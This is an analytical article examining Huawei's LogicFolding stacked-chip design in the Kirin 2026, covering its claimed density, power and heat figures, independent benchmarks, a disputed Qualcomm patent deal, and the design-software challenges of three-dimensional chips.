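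Some pads are probably spares. He Tingbo writes that the vertical connections reach a yield of nearly 100% with "smart redundancy". If one connection in a million failed, a chip with 5 million signal connections would average five failures, and fewer than 1% of chips would have none. If every signal had a second pad and the failures were independent, only about one chip in 200,000 would lose a signal.

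### Folding a circuit

To fold a block, designers find its longest and slowest connections and place the gates at the two ends on different dies, one above the other. The signal then crosses a bonding pad a few micrometres away, whereas on a flat chip it might travel hundreds of micrometres sideways. In the running-total circuit from the first section, the adder could sit directly above the flip-flops that feed it.

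Geometry gives a rough estimate of how much the wires shorten on average. A square block spread evenly over two layers has half the footprint, so each side is 1/√2, or 71%, of its former length. If the wires shrink in proportion, they become 29% shorter. Three layers would shorten them by 42% and four by 50%, so each additional layer helps less than the one before.

He Tingbo reports that wires on folded paths measured 20% shorter in typical cores and up to 70% shorter on some critical paths. The clock wiring of one block shrank by 28%, and the number of gates that refresh the clock signal fell from 43,600 to 19,000. The size of the clock network matters for power because the clock switches at every tick, even when the circuit has nothing to compute.

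Each access to the chip's fast on-chip memory, or SRAM, has to charge long wires that run past whole rows and columns of storage cells. According to the May paper, folding these wires raised the memory's operating frequency by more than 40%. The paper also reports that a separate method, which adjusts the clock signal's arrival time after manufacture, improved the whole chip's performance by more than 5%. Shorter wires may therefore not account for all of the nearly 13% increase in clock frequency.

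### How much logic did Huawei fold?

In the fastest CPU core, most execution units, which do the arithmetic, sit on the upper die. The core's caches, small memories for data it is about to use, sit on the lower die, directly below the units that load and store data. Bùi reports the same arrangement for the GPU, the NPU and the modem. The lower die also holds input-output circuits and clock generators. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits and asks how much logic the chip really stacks.

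He Tingbo's May paper describes LogicFolding as splitting the gates of a single critical path across two dies. This is more ambitious than moving only the caches to a second die, which would be a denser version of the processors AMD already sells with an extra die of cache bonded to them.

The number of signals suggests that Huawei did split circuits more finely than AMD. Huawei said in November that the chip had more than 5 million signal connections, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). If the chip had 200 separate memories, each with 2,000 wires to the logic above, that would make 400,000 connections, less than a tenth of Huawei's figure. But some signals may use several pads, and die photographs don't show which gates belong to the same path. A few thousand gates are also easy to overlook between the large, regular memories that stand out in the photographs.

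A critical path can also run through a cache. When a core loads a number from the cache, the request has to get there and the number has to come back before the calculation can continue. Putting the cache under the core shortens both trips. This counts as LogicFolding because Huawei's definition includes memory, although the name suggests that the logic itself is folded.

Geekerwan attributes the upper die to SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one to the older N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) found N+3 in the chip's flat predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. If Geekerwan is right, Huawei improved its chip without a new process and used an older one for half of the silicon.

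### Counting transistors

Density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. That is an increase of 53.5%, the figure Huawei gave in November, though He Tingbo rounds it up to 55% in both of her papers. She equates the increase with three years of shrinking transistors, but Huawei's densities rose by only 23% from 2023 to 2025, so her comparison either understates the increase or refers to an earlier period.

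The way Huawei counts makes a bigger difference. Its formula for one layer is

density = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and the cell height is the height of the rows in which logic gates sit. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the flat predecessor and measured these at 57 and 228 nanometres, according to 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). With those values, Huawei's formula gives 154 million, almost exactly Huawei's number, but SemiAnalysis's own estimate of the density is only 113.4 million. The formula's result is about 36% higher because it assumes that every position in every row holds a pair of transistors, while real gates need gaps between them.

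Adding a full N+2 layer, at the 126 million Huawei gave for its 2023 chip, would bring the total to 281 million. Huawei's figure of 238 million is 15% lower. The vias take up some of the lower die and input-output circuits are less dense than logic, which may explain some of the gap, but He Tingbo doesn't show how she combined the two layers.

He Tingbo writes that folding packs more transistors into "roughly the same silicon area". This is true of the chip's footprint, which is close to the 122 square millimetres that IT之家 gives for a chip of the previous generation. But the new chip has two dies with a total of 241 square millimetres of silicon, so each transistor takes up about 30% more silicon than before. Huawei also has to pay for bonding the dies. She calls the approach economically viable but publishes no costs.

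The yield is also unknown. IT之家 quotes an analyst who expects each die to have a better yield than the previous chip because it is smaller, but the difference in area is only about 1%. The same analyst suspects that the complete package has a low yield, because Huawei uses the chip only in its most expensive phones. Cheaper Mate 90 models have flat chips. Yu Chengdong, who heads Huawei's consumer business, said more phones would use LogicFolding and hoped that Chinese chip production would keep growing, according to 快科技's *麒麟9050 Pro首创逻辑折叠技术* (2026). This sounds like a supply problem, though phone makers often keep their best chip for their top models.

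### Less power for the same work

For her September paper, He Tingbo compared the blocks of Kirin 2026 with those of the flat Kirin 9030 Pro. Huawei's engineers first measured power with both chips delivering the same performance, then ran the new chip at full speed.

| Block | Performance held equal | Power | Performance at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU | 29 trillion operations per second | −66% | +141% |
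| GPU | 61 frames per second | −58% | +42% |
| CPU performance core | Score in HNX, a benchmark based on common phone apps | −41% | +18% |
| DSP | Same workload | −25% | not given |

Comparing power at equal performance is fair, because almost any chip uses less power if it does less work. The paper does not state how many chips the engineers measured or how much the results varied from chip to chip. The GPU result comes from the most demanding frame of one game, so it may not apply to other games.

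He Tingbo compares a chip to an office worker who spends more energy commuting than working, because moving a bit along a wire takes more energy than computing it. In her analogy, folding saves energy by moving the worker's home closer to the office. Shorter wires do save energy, because they have less capacitance to charge, but her own figures for the NPU suggest that they contributed only a small part of the saving.

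### Where did the NPU's saving come from?

The power a circuit uses for switching is

P = α · C · V² · f

where α is here the share of the capacitance that switches at each tick, C the total capacitance, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Huawei lowered the NPU's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and its frequency by 63%. With the same circuit, these two changes would leave

(0.55 / 0.85)² × 0.37 = 0.42 × 0.37 ≈ 0.16

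or about 16% of the original power. Huawei measured 34%. So α · C must have risen to about 2.2 times its old value, meaning that far more hardware was switching at each tick. The old NPU had one big core and two small ones, and the new one has four big cores.

The calculation becomes clearer per operation. At 37% of the clock frequency, the new NPU has to do 2.7 times as much work per tick to reach the same 29 trillion operations per second. It does so with 2.2 times the switched capacitance, which makes about 19% less per operation. The saving therefore splits into two factors:

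0.42 (lower voltage) × 0.81 (less capacitance per operation) = 0.34

Shorter wires can explain the second factor, although the change from small to big cores may also have contributed. Without the second factor, the NPU would still have used 58% less power. The split is approximate because the formula leaves out leakage, which makes up roughly a tenth of a phone chip's power. At full speed the NPU runs at 0.7 volts, and the same factors predict that it uses about 32% more power than its predecessor, which did less than half the work. He Tingbo confirms that the NPU's power density at full speed exceeds the old chip's, which is consistent with this prediction.

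The NPU's slower clock was enough by itself to allow the lower voltage. By the approximation used for GloryBolt, with a threshold of 0.3 volts, gates become about 80% slower when the voltage drops from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, while the time between clock ticks grew by 170%. Shorter wires could also have made the lower voltage possible, because a faster path leaves time for slower gates.

The CPU core lost only 9% of its clock frequency, and its voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, according to the second version of the May paper. The lower voltage alone would leave 67% of the power, and Huawei measured 59%. By the same approximation, the gates became 19% slower, but the time between clock ticks grew by only 10%. Something else must therefore have made the slowest paths about 8% faster, and shorter wires are the obvious candidate. So the CPU gives better evidence for LogicFolding than the NPU does,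 although its saving is smaller.

He Tingbo partly agrees. Later in the paper she writes that even more of the saving came from lower voltage than from the shorter "commute", and that folding made room for the extra cores. But the paper has no comparison with a flat NPU that also has four big cores, which could run at the same low voltage and clock frequency. By the estimate above, that flat NPU would need 42% of the old power instead of 34%.

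It would also need much more room. The published figures imply how much, because power density is power divided by footprint. The NPU's power fell to 34% and its power density to 27%, so its footprint must have grown:

0.34 / 0.27 ≈ 1.26

The new NPU's footprint is therefore about 26% larger than that of the Kirin 9030 Pro's NPU, and because it has two layers, it uses about 2.5 times as much silicon. Yet in her discussion of heat, He Tingbo writes that folding "shrinks the footprint of the NPU and other hot blocks". Both statements can be true if she means a smaller footprint than the same four cores would have on a flat chip. Some of the 73% fall in power density comes from spreading the heat over a larger area than in the Kirin 9030 Pro.

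In its November marketing, Huawei gave another set of figures, with efficiency gains of 66% for the NPU and 45% for the GPU, according to 凤凰网科技. A 45% gain in efficiency cuts the power needed for the same work by 31%, not 58%. Huawei may have averaged over more games, which would make the lower figure more useful to phone buyers.

### Will a stacked chip overheat?

Many chip engineers expect heat to prevent chipmakers from stacking logic on logic. Two layers of transistors produce heat within the same footprint, and the heat from one layer has to pass through the other to escape. If it can't escape quickly enough, the chip has to run slower or it will wear out sooner.

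Folding cut the DSP's power by 25% but its footprint by 40%, so its power density rose. He Tingbo reports a 24% rise, which agrees with dividing 0.75 by 0.60 to get 1.25. A designer who uses folding mainly to shrink a block will therefore make it hotter. In Kirin 2027 silicon, the folded DSP used 47% less power than the flat one and had a lower power density, so Huawei must have given it more than 53% of the flat version's footprint.

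He Tingbo answers the heat objection by arguing that transistors fail because of their own temperature, not the chip's total power. She writes that the temperature differs by only a few degrees vertically, and that designers can place the hottest circuits where heat escapes most easily. They also have to avoid stacking hot spots.

A simple estimate supports her on the average. The temperature difference across a layer is

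ΔT = q · d / k

where q is the heat flow per unit of area, d the thickness and k the thermal conductivity. Suppose the two dies' metal and insulation are 10 micrometres thick together and conduct about 1 watt per metre and degree. If 5 watts spread evenly over 120 square millimetres, the difference is about 0.4 °C. But if a busy core concentrates 2 watts on 2 square millimetres, it is 10 °C. Local hot spots are therefore the real danger, as He Tingbo says.

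Her argument that stacking lowers the watts per cubic millimetre is weaker. Heat leaves a phone chip mainly through its surface, and a second layer adds volume but no surface area. Her claim that the chip "ran cooler" also rests on power measurements. She writes that the transistors stayed within their temperature limits but publishes no temperatures. At full speed, the NPU, GPU and CPU core have a higher power density than on the old chip, so the favourable results apply only while Huawei limits performance.

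The arrangement of the dies also makes Kirin 2026 an easier test of heat control than a chip with busy execution units on both dies would be. Huawei put most of the caches on the lower die, and caches usually produce less heat per square millimetre than execution units. The investment research firm Bernstein found that the new chip controls heat better than its predecessor, but the firm still counts heat and yield among the open problems for mass production, according to 快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026).

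### What did outside testers find?

Huawei's launch figures exaggerate the effect of folding because they compare the new phone with an older model. TechNode (2026) reports that the new phone performs 42% better overall than the previous phone with the same type of screen. According to TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026), that previous phone used the Kirin 9020 from 2024. Some of the gain therefore came from the flat chip that Huawei released in between.

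Geekerwan tested the new chip against more suitable competitors. 快科技's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026) lists the scores in Geekbench 7, a standard test of processor speed:

| Chip | Released | One core | All cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro | 2025 | 3,421 | 10,099 |
| MediaTek Dimensity 9400 | 2024 | 2,520 | 8,571 |
| Apple A17 Pro | 2023 | 2,725 | 7,784 |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 | 2023 | 1,987 | 7,126 |
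| Kirin 2026 | 2026 | 1,813 | 8,159 |
| Kirin 9030 Pro | 2025 | 1,596 | 6,802 |

The new chip is 14% faster than the Kirin 9030 Pro on one core and 20% faster on all cores. Its clock frequency is 12.7% higher, which explains nearly all of the single-core gain. This fits 快科技's statement that Huawei changed little else in the CPU core design.

Geekbench 7 does not yet fully support Huawei's operating system. This incomplete support lowered the chip's clock frequency during the test, and a thin folding phone also cools its chip poorly. 快科技 estimates that the true performance is 10% to 15% higher than the test showed. With 15% added, the single-core score would be about 2,085 points, still well below the score of Apple's chip from 2023.

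Bernstein estimates that Huawei is now about three years behind Apple, down from four. It cites a multi-core test in which Kirin 2026 beat the A17 Pro. The multi-core result in Geekbench 7 supports this estimate, but the single-core result suggests a larger gap. Such a difference follows from He Tingbo's account, because her engineers can use extra transistors to run more cores at lower voltages, which does little for a task that has to run on a single core.

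The most valuable independent result is Geekerwan's finding that the new CPU uses over 30% less power than the Kirin 9030 Pro at the same clock frequency. Huawei's figure of 41% is for equal performance, which the new core can reach at a slightly lower frequency and voltage, so the two results are consistent. Independent tests of the NPU's power use at a fixed workload would be more informative than another speed test, because Huawei claims the largest saving there.

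### Did Qualcomm license LogicFolding?

In October 2026 a patent deal briefly looked like a foreign endorsement of LogicFolding. Huawei and the American chipmaker Qualcomm announced a broad agreement to use each other's patents (Huawei, 2026). Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Licenses Patents on Huawei’s LogicFolding Chip Tech* (2026) reported, citing a Huawei spokesperson, that the deal covered the patents behind LogicFolding. Bloomberg added that the deal helped to validate Huawei's chipmaking.

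The next day, Qualcomm told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, as 王 reported, that claims of a link between the agreement and LogicFolding were untrue. It also disputed reports that it would pay Huawei more than it received, but confirmed that it would buy some of Huawei's American patents. Yicai Global's *Huawei, Qualcomm Ink Multi-Year Patent Deal Covering 5G, AI* lists computing, AI and networking among the patents' fields.

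The terms are confidential, so nobody outside the two companies can settle the dispute. A licence that broadly covers computing patents might include some on stacked chips even if the negotiators never discussed them. Companies often take out such licences to avoid lawsuits, so even a confirmed licence would be poor evidence that Qualcomm wanted to build chips this way. The teardowns and power measurements are better evidence.

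### The plan up to 2031

In October, 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reported that Kirin 2027's test results had so far met expectations. He Tingbo calls the folding in Kirin 2026 deliberately conservative and expects to fold more of the CPU over the next three to five years. She also wants to end the through-silicon vias at a lower metal layer, which would free more than 30% of the upper wiring for signals. Later chips may have three or more layers.

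Huawei's target for 2031 is a density equivalent to that of a 1.4-nanometre process, according to KOCPC. Wccftech gives the targets as more than 400 million transistors per square millimetre and a clock frequency of 5 GHz. 虎嗅网's summary gives a density of only 295 million. The two density figures may be the same target counted in different ways. For the flat chip, SemiAnalysis's density estimate is 113.4/154 of the figure from Huawei's formula, and multiplying 400 million by that ratio gives about 295 million.

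Huawei's roadmap reaches 277 million in 2029 after annual increases of 4% to 6%, but getting from there to the target of 400 million in 2031 would take about 20% a year. Adding a third layer could produce such a jump. The May paper has a more cautious timeline, with 400 million as a level for the period up to 2035, which would need only about 6% a year. Meeting the 2031 goals would also require the clock frequency to rise by about 12% a year from 4 GHz in 2029, compared with 8% or 9% in the years before.

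Even if Huawei meets the density target, its chips won't be equivalent to 1.4-nanometre chips in other respects. The comparison is between several layers of larger transistors and one layer of smaller ones. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, an advantage that stacking can't provide. Other companies stack their chips too, and according to 虎嗅网, the most advanced stacked chips already exceed Huawei's density target for 2031.

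## Why do tools made for flat chips fall short on stacked ones?

In her May 2026 paper, He Tingbo calls a "τ-native" toolchain "the single most important enabling investment for the next decade". She means design software that is open, works in three dimensions from the start, and calculates heat and supply voltage together with signal delays. On 15 October 2026 Huang Yu, Huawei's chief scientist for chip design software, told a trade fair that design tools were the biggest challenge for the Tau scaling law, though he also mentioned difficulties in manufacturing, engineering and system design. He Tingbo has the same priority even though she runs Huawei's entire chip business, whereas Huang might be expected to put his own field first.

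Tools for flat chips are built for designs whose gates all lie in one plane and come from one wafer. A LogicFolding chip meets neither condition, and this affects almost every step between synthesis and sign-off.

### Dividing a circuit cell by cell

Companies that stack chips often divide a design by block, for example with a cache on one die and a processor core on the other. Twenty blocks can be divided between two dies in about a million ways, and experienced engineers can rule out most of them. LogicFolding can put each cell (a gate or flip-flop) on either die. For a circuit with 84,000 cells, the number of possible divisions has more than 25,000 digits.

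Partitioning programs therefore look for a good division rather than the best one. A typical program starts with a rough division that fills both dies about equally. It then moves individual cells to the other die if this reduces the number of connections between the dies, because each connection needs a bonding pad.

Such a count gives an urgent signal no more importance than one with plenty of time to spare. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ReSynP3D*, give each connection a weight instead:

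w = 1 + λ · c^γ

Here c is 0 for the connection with the most time to spare and 1 for the one with the least, while λ and γ determine how much urgency matters. With λ = 4 and γ = 2, the most urgent connection has a weight of 5, so splitting it counts as much as splitting five relaxed ones. Ren and colleagues tested the weights on eight circuits, each in a 7- and a 45-nanometre process model. The weights changed nothing in eight of the 16 cases. In the other eight, they improved the slowest path by 98 picoseconds on average, but three of those eight did not benefit.

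The rule for keeping the dies equally full can matter even more. In *CU-3D*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) designed ten stacked circuits with Synopsys's synthesis tool and Cadence's placement and routing tool, using an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. For one of them, an image compression circuit, they first required the dies to be equally full in every small region of the chip. This separated groups of closely connected cells, and 6,211 data signals had to cross between the dies. When they balanced the dies only as a whole, the number fell to 561, and the slowest path became 346 picoseconds faster.

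But fewer crossings are not always better. In the same experiment, the number of clock pads rose from 293 to 471, and Wang and colleagues warn against using either the number of pads or the total wire length as a universal target. Their largest circuit, the Ariane133 processor, has about 100,000 signal and clock pads per square millimetre. Kirin 2026 averages about 41,000 signal connections per square millimetre, which fits Huawei's statement that it folded only selected paths.

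The best choice of gates also depends on how the circuit is divided between the dies. Suppose a circuit needs two outputs, "a and b and c and d" and "b and c and d and e". If it combines the inputs in that order, *a* passes through three gates before the first output. If it combines *b*, *c* and *d* first and uses the result for both outputs, *a* passes through only one. When *a* arrives late and its path also crosses between the dies, the second version is much faster. A conventional synthesis tool can't account for this, because it chooses the gates before any of them has a position.

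Ren and colleagues therefore rebuild the slowest logic between rounds of placement, when positions are roughly known, and then decide which die each new gate should go on. The method raised the achievable clock frequency in all 16 cases, by 9.1% on average and at best from 0.64 to 0.85 GHz. In one case, it also increased power use by about 15% and area by 12%. In two others, few of the slowest paths ran through the rebuilt logic, so the method may not explain the gains.

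### Placing cells in a volume

A placement tool compares a huge number of possible positions, so it needs a quick estimate of wire length. It usually draws the smallest rectangle around all the cells on a connection and adds the rectangle's width and height.

On a stacked chip, this estimate can be half the true length. Suppose a connection joins two cells 40 micrometres apart on the lower die to two cells directly above them on the upper die. Viewed from above, the rectangle around the cells is 40 micrometres long and has no width, so the estimate is 40 micrometres. But if the connection has a single pad, each die needs its own 40-micrometre wire, and the true length is 80. Liao, Zhao and colleagues model the wires on the two dies separately in *Analytical Die-to-Die 3D Placement with Bistratal Wirelength Model and GPU Acceleration* (2023). In this example, a second pad would make one of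 the wires unnecessary, so the tool also has to weigh shorter wiring against extra pads.

He Tingbo wants tools to make such trade-offs under a "unified cost function". Her paper does not specify one, but a simple version could look like this:

cost = wire length + a · overlap + b · pads + c · heat

The factors a, b and c set how much the tool weighs each goal against the others. If b is 5 micrometres per pad, the tool adds a pad only if the pad saves more than 5 micrometres of wire. Because a single function covers both wire length and heat, the tool can make a wire slightly longer to avoid a hot spot, which isn't possible when one program places the cells and another calculates the heat days later.

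Fewer pads are also usable than their spacing would allow. Wang and colleagues used a spacing of 0.5 micrometres, a third of Kirin 2026's. One 6-by-6-micrometre window of the image compression circuit had 144 possible pad positions. Obstacles such as power wires ruled out 40 of them. Of the rest, 56 could carry data or clock signals and 48 could carry power.

If the tool assigns pads to data signals before the clock, a data signal can also take the only position that would suit the clock connection for a group of flip-flops. Wang and colleagues had the tool choose data and clock positions together, which made the slowest path 87 picoseconds faster, though total wire length grew by 0.5%.

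### When does a vertical connection save time?

He Tingbo's condition for folding is that it must save more delay than the vertical connection adds. The wire from the earlier examples has a resistance of 12.5 ohms and a capacitance of 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre, and the gate that drives it has a resistance of 2,000 ohms. Suppose that folding shortens the wire to 30% of its length, and that the vertical connection in the middle adds 100 ohms and 5 femtofarads. These values are illustrative, not Huawei's.

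A flat wire of 100 micrometres has a delay of 52.5 picoseconds. At 30 micrometres and without a vertical connection, it would have a delay of 13.1, so the benefit is 39.4 picoseconds. The vertical connection adds 11.5 picoseconds, of which 10 arise because the gate has to charge another 5 femtofarads through its own resistance. The condition is met:

39.4 > 11.5

Folding saves 27.9 picoseconds. The result is different for short wires:

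| Length of the flat wire | Flat delay | Folded delay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 µm | 8.5 ps | 12.9 ps | 4.4 ps slower |
| 50 µm | 23.1 ps | 17.2 ps | 6.0 ps faster |
| 100 µm | 52.5 ps | 24.6 ps | 27.9 ps faster |
| 200 µm | 130 ps | 41.2 ps | 88.8 ps faster |

The break-even length is about 34 micrometres. It would fall to about 18 micrometres if the vertical connection had a capacitance of only 2.5 femtofarads, and many more wires would be worth folding. He Tingbo likewise expects the boundary to move as the pads get closer together. The example leaves out the benefit of a larger effective area, which is harder to express in picoseconds for a single wire.

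A tool has to make this decision for every connection before the final wires exist. Ren and colleagues estimate the penalty from the layout by comparing the median delay of connections that cross between the dies with that of similar connections that stay on one die. They then pass the difference to the synthesis program.

### Timing a path across two wafers

A timing tool for flat chips can treat all gates on a chip as similarly fast or slow, apart from small local differences. But the two dies in a stacked chip come from different wafers, which may be from different production lots or even made with different manufacturing processes. He Tingbo writes that threshold voltage, transistor current and wire properties vary considerably more between wafers than within one.

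The number of cases to check therefore grows. If each wafer can be slow, typical or fast, a flat chip has three cases and a stack of two dies has nine. A flat chip that needs 25 combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and voltage would need 625 as a stack if the two dies were completely independent. The real number is lower, because bonded dies have similar temperatures and may share a power supply, but someone has to decide which combinations can safely be skipped.

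The variation partly cancels out over a long path. If the speeds of the wafers vary independently by 5%, a path that lies half on each die varies by only about 3.5%. Variation in the clock is a bigger problem. Suppose the clock signal normally takes 100 picoseconds to reach the flip-flops on either die, but the lower wafer is 8% fast and the upper one 8% slow. The signal then reaches the flip-flops on the lower die after 92 picoseconds and those on the upper die after 108.

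Suppose a flip-flop on the lower die sends a bit to one on the upper die, and the trip takes 30 picoseconds. The receiving flip-flop needs its old input to stay unchanged for 20 picoseconds after the tick. With identical wafers, the new bit arrives at 130 picoseconds, 10 later than the earliest permitted time of 120. With the mismatched wafers, it arrives at 122, which is 6 before the earliest permitted time of 128. The new bit therefore overwrites the old one too early, and a slower clock would not help.

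Shorter wires make this fault more likely, because signals arrive sooner. The tool can add gates that delay the signal, but they take up area and use power. He Tingbo says variation between wafers mainly affects the clock network and these safety margins. She proposes circuits that compensate for the variation after manufacture.

Wang and colleagues analysed timing only for typical transistors at 0.7 volts and 25 °C. On the slowest path, their stacked circuits were 1 to 28 picoseconds faster than the flat versions. In the example, the difference between the wafers alone shifts the clock by 16 picoseconds, so some of these gains might disappear in a full timing check. The researchers leave that check to future work.

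### The area around vertical connections

Through-silicon vias take up silicon, unlike the copper pads between the dies, which lie above the transistors. Each via also needs a keep-out zone without transistors. He Tingbo gives an upper limit of 1.5 micrometres for both the width of a via and this zone. If the zone extends 1.5 micrometres on every side, a via of that width blocks a square of 4.5 by 4.5 micrometres, or about 20 square micrometres. At the density Huawei gives for its 2023 chip, 2,500 transistors would fit there.

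Kirin 2026's 80,000 vias would block 1.6 square millimetres, or 1.3% of the lower die, far below Geekerwan's estimate of 8%. Part of the difference could come from strips between the vias that are too small for useful rows of cells. A tool that only adds up the free area would miss these losses.

Obstacles on one die can also restrict the other. Wang and colleagues describe a memory on the lower die that leaves room for a cell above it but blocks the pad this cell would need. A flat-chip tool that works on the upper die alone would treat the position as free. In another example, the tool places a clock gate correctly in its row, but a memory interrupts the supply wire and leaves the gate with no connection to ground. They therefore check both supply connections before letting the tool add a gate.

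### Heat and voltage from both dies

The temperature of a circuit depends on its own power and on the power of whatever lies above or below it. Suppose that each watt in a small region heats that region by 5 °C and the region directly opposite on the other die by 4 °C. The temperature rise is then

ΔT = 5 · P_own + 4 · P_opposite

If two 2-watt circuits lie on top of each other, each heats up by 18 °C. A program that examines each die separately would report 10 °C. If a 0.2-watt cache replaced one of the circuits, the other would heat up by 10.8 °C.

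A program that considers only wire length tends to stack busy circuits that exchange many signals, because that shortens the wires between them. This is often the worst arrangement for heat. He Tingbo's September paper says that design tools have to "actively interleave hot and cool logic" across the dies. Heat also affects timing, because hotter wires have higher resistance, which slows signals. Hotter transistors leak more current, which produces more heat. If the tool enlarges the gates on a slow path to speed it up, the larger gates use more power and heat both dies further.

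The supply voltage creates a similar loop. A voltage drop on the upper die slows only the part of a path on that die, so the timing tool needs voltages for both dies at the same moment. Improving the supply uses pads that could otherwise carry signals. In Ariane133, 7,218 of the 11,597 pads (62%) supply power.

In the usual workflow, according to 中国电子报, one team draws the wires and hands over the layout, and the last team calculates the heat. If that team finds the stacked chip would overheat, the project may have to start over. A τ-native toolchain is supposed to calculate signals and heat together from the first version of the layout. Wang and colleagues produced layouts that passed every spacing and connection check, but they haven't yet analysed heat or supply voltage.

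### Making a flat-chip tool handle two dies

Most researchers adapt flat-chip tools for stacked chips instead of writing new ones, an approach called pseudo-3D. Lu, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), at Georgia Tech and NVIDIA, write that the best current methods for stacked chips still extend commercial placement and routing software made for flat ones.

The basic trick is to describe the stack to the software as a flat chip with more wiring. *Open3DBench* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a process that has ten metal layers and adds a mirrored copy of them on top, making a single chip with 20. It defines the bonding pads as ordinary connections between the tenth and eleventh layers. Each gate in the library gets a second version for the upper die, with its pins in the upper layers. The routing tool can then draw wires through the entire stack.

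The placement tool would still report an error wherever two cells overlap, even if they are on different dies. In *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research*, Jiang, Kahng and colleagues (2026) solve this by placing one die at a time. They keep the other die's cells fixed and exclude them from the overlap check, then swap the dies and repeat. Their scripts work with open-source programs, commercial ones or a mix of both.

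An older method, Compact-2D, starts with a flat layout of the whole circuit. It reduces the calculated resistance and capacitance of the wires to imitate a stacked chip, then compresses the layout to the smaller footprint and assigns each cell to a die. The first layout is only a guess, because which wires have to cross between dies isn't determined until the cells are assigned.

Pseudo-3D methods benefit from decades of work on the underlying tools, including their accurate final checks. But each step takes the previous one's decisions as given, which can greatly affect the result. When Wang and colleagues used the same tools to place an image compression circuit in two different orders, it missed its timing target by 1,580 picoseconds with the lower die placed first, but by only 551 with the upper die first.

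For five circuits, they also compared stacked versions with flat ones from the same commercial tools:

| Circuit | Slowest path | Power | Wire length | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | 18 ps faster | −12.5% | −0.4% | −35.6% |
| AES | 3 ps faster | −4.9% | +3.9% | −36.6% |
| Mini | 22 ps faster | −15.3% | −11.0% | −36.7% |
| s35932 | 28 ps faster | −13.7% | +15.4% | −39.4% |
| Ariane133 | 1 ps faster | −7.8% | −8.7% | −40.0% |

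Two of the circuits became faster even though their total wire length increased. For AES and Mini, Wang and colleagues also compared the same connection in the flat and stacked versions. In the stacked version, its wires were 9 to 14 picoseconds slower, but its gates were 64 to 71 picoseconds faster. The exact cause is unclear because the tool may have chosen different gates for the stacked version, but the simple explanation for LogicFolding, that shorter wires make faster paths, doesn't describe every circuit.

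Looking only at the slowest path also gives too favourable a picture. In Rocket, Mini and Ariane133, the total shortfall of all the paths that missed their timing target grew, by 76% in Ariane133. Although their footprint is smaller, the stacked circuits use 20% to 29% more silicon than the flat ones because they have two dies.

Shi and colleagues report larger gains when they put most of the memories on a separate die. Their method cut wire length by 20%, timing shortfalls by 42% and area by 51% compared with an open-source flow for flat chips. But they used a 45-nanometre process model, and the open-source flow is easier to beat than a commercial tool. Wang and colleagues note that, for designs with logic on both dies, Open3DBench assumes a perfect clock and still produces layouts that violate manufacturing rules.

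### Placing cells in three dimensions from the start

The alternative, called true-3D placement, treats height as another coordinate. One common method models the cells as electric charges that repel each other and their connections as springs that pull them together. At first a cell can sit anywhere between the two dies, but as the calculation proceeds, the program pushes it towards one or the other. The program therefore chooses the die and the position together, so an early decision about the die doesn't restrict everything that follows.

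In *Differentiable Partitioning With Dual-Max 3D Wirelength Model and Hybrid Bonding Terminal Awareness*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out several weaknesses in these methods. They produce only a rough placement, which other programs have to refine on each die. They mainly minimise wire length, though a real layout has to meet many other conditions. Moving the pads from their ideal positions to permitted ones can also lengthen the wires on both dies at once. Jiang, Shi and colleagues try to improve the pseudo-3D approach by dividing the circuit with a mathematical optimisation instead of rules of thumb.

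No one has yet shown publicly that either approach can handle a flagship chip. Ren and colleagues' circuits have between 6,500 and 84,000 cells, while a single block of a large processor can have several million. Their open-source flow took about three hours for a circuit with 53,000 cells and about an hour and a half for the one with 84,000. If run time grew in proportion to cell count, a block with 5 million cells would take four to twelve days per run. Commercial software is faster, but a design team needs many runs.

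### How good is Peking University's prototype?

Two days after He Tingbo presented the Tau scaling law in May 2026, Peking University announced a true-3D tool made for LogicFolding. 半导体产业纵横's *韬（τ）定律对EDA提出哪些新要求?* (2026) reports that the university's researchers criticised pseudo-3D tools for fixing each module to one die after synthesis. Their tool lets individual cells move between dies and can restructure logic across them. One of the university's researchers, Yibo Lin, had already co-written Liao and colleagues' 2023 paper on the subject.

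According to TrendForce, early tests on open-source, industry-grade designs showed 30% less total wire than conventional design software produced, along with better performance and lower temperatures. These results come from a press release and a newspaper report, not a paper with data. The circuits' names and sizes and the identity of the comparison software are not public.

Simple geometry predicts that stacking a circuit on two dies shortens its wires by 29%. If the researchers compared their tool with a flat layout, a 30% reduction is therefore roughly what any good stacking tool should achieve. It would be a remarkable improvement if they compared it with a pseudo-3D tool on the same two dies. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that total wire length is a poor guide to speed, so the frequency and power of the finished circuits would be more useful figures.

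Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* (2026) calls the prototype a very long way from commercial software. Chipmakers trust a tool only after years of development, close work with foundries and a large number of manufactured designs. This is a fair objection to using the prototype for a product soon, but a commercial tool could adopt its ideas well before the prototype itself is ready.

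### Is the field new for everyone?

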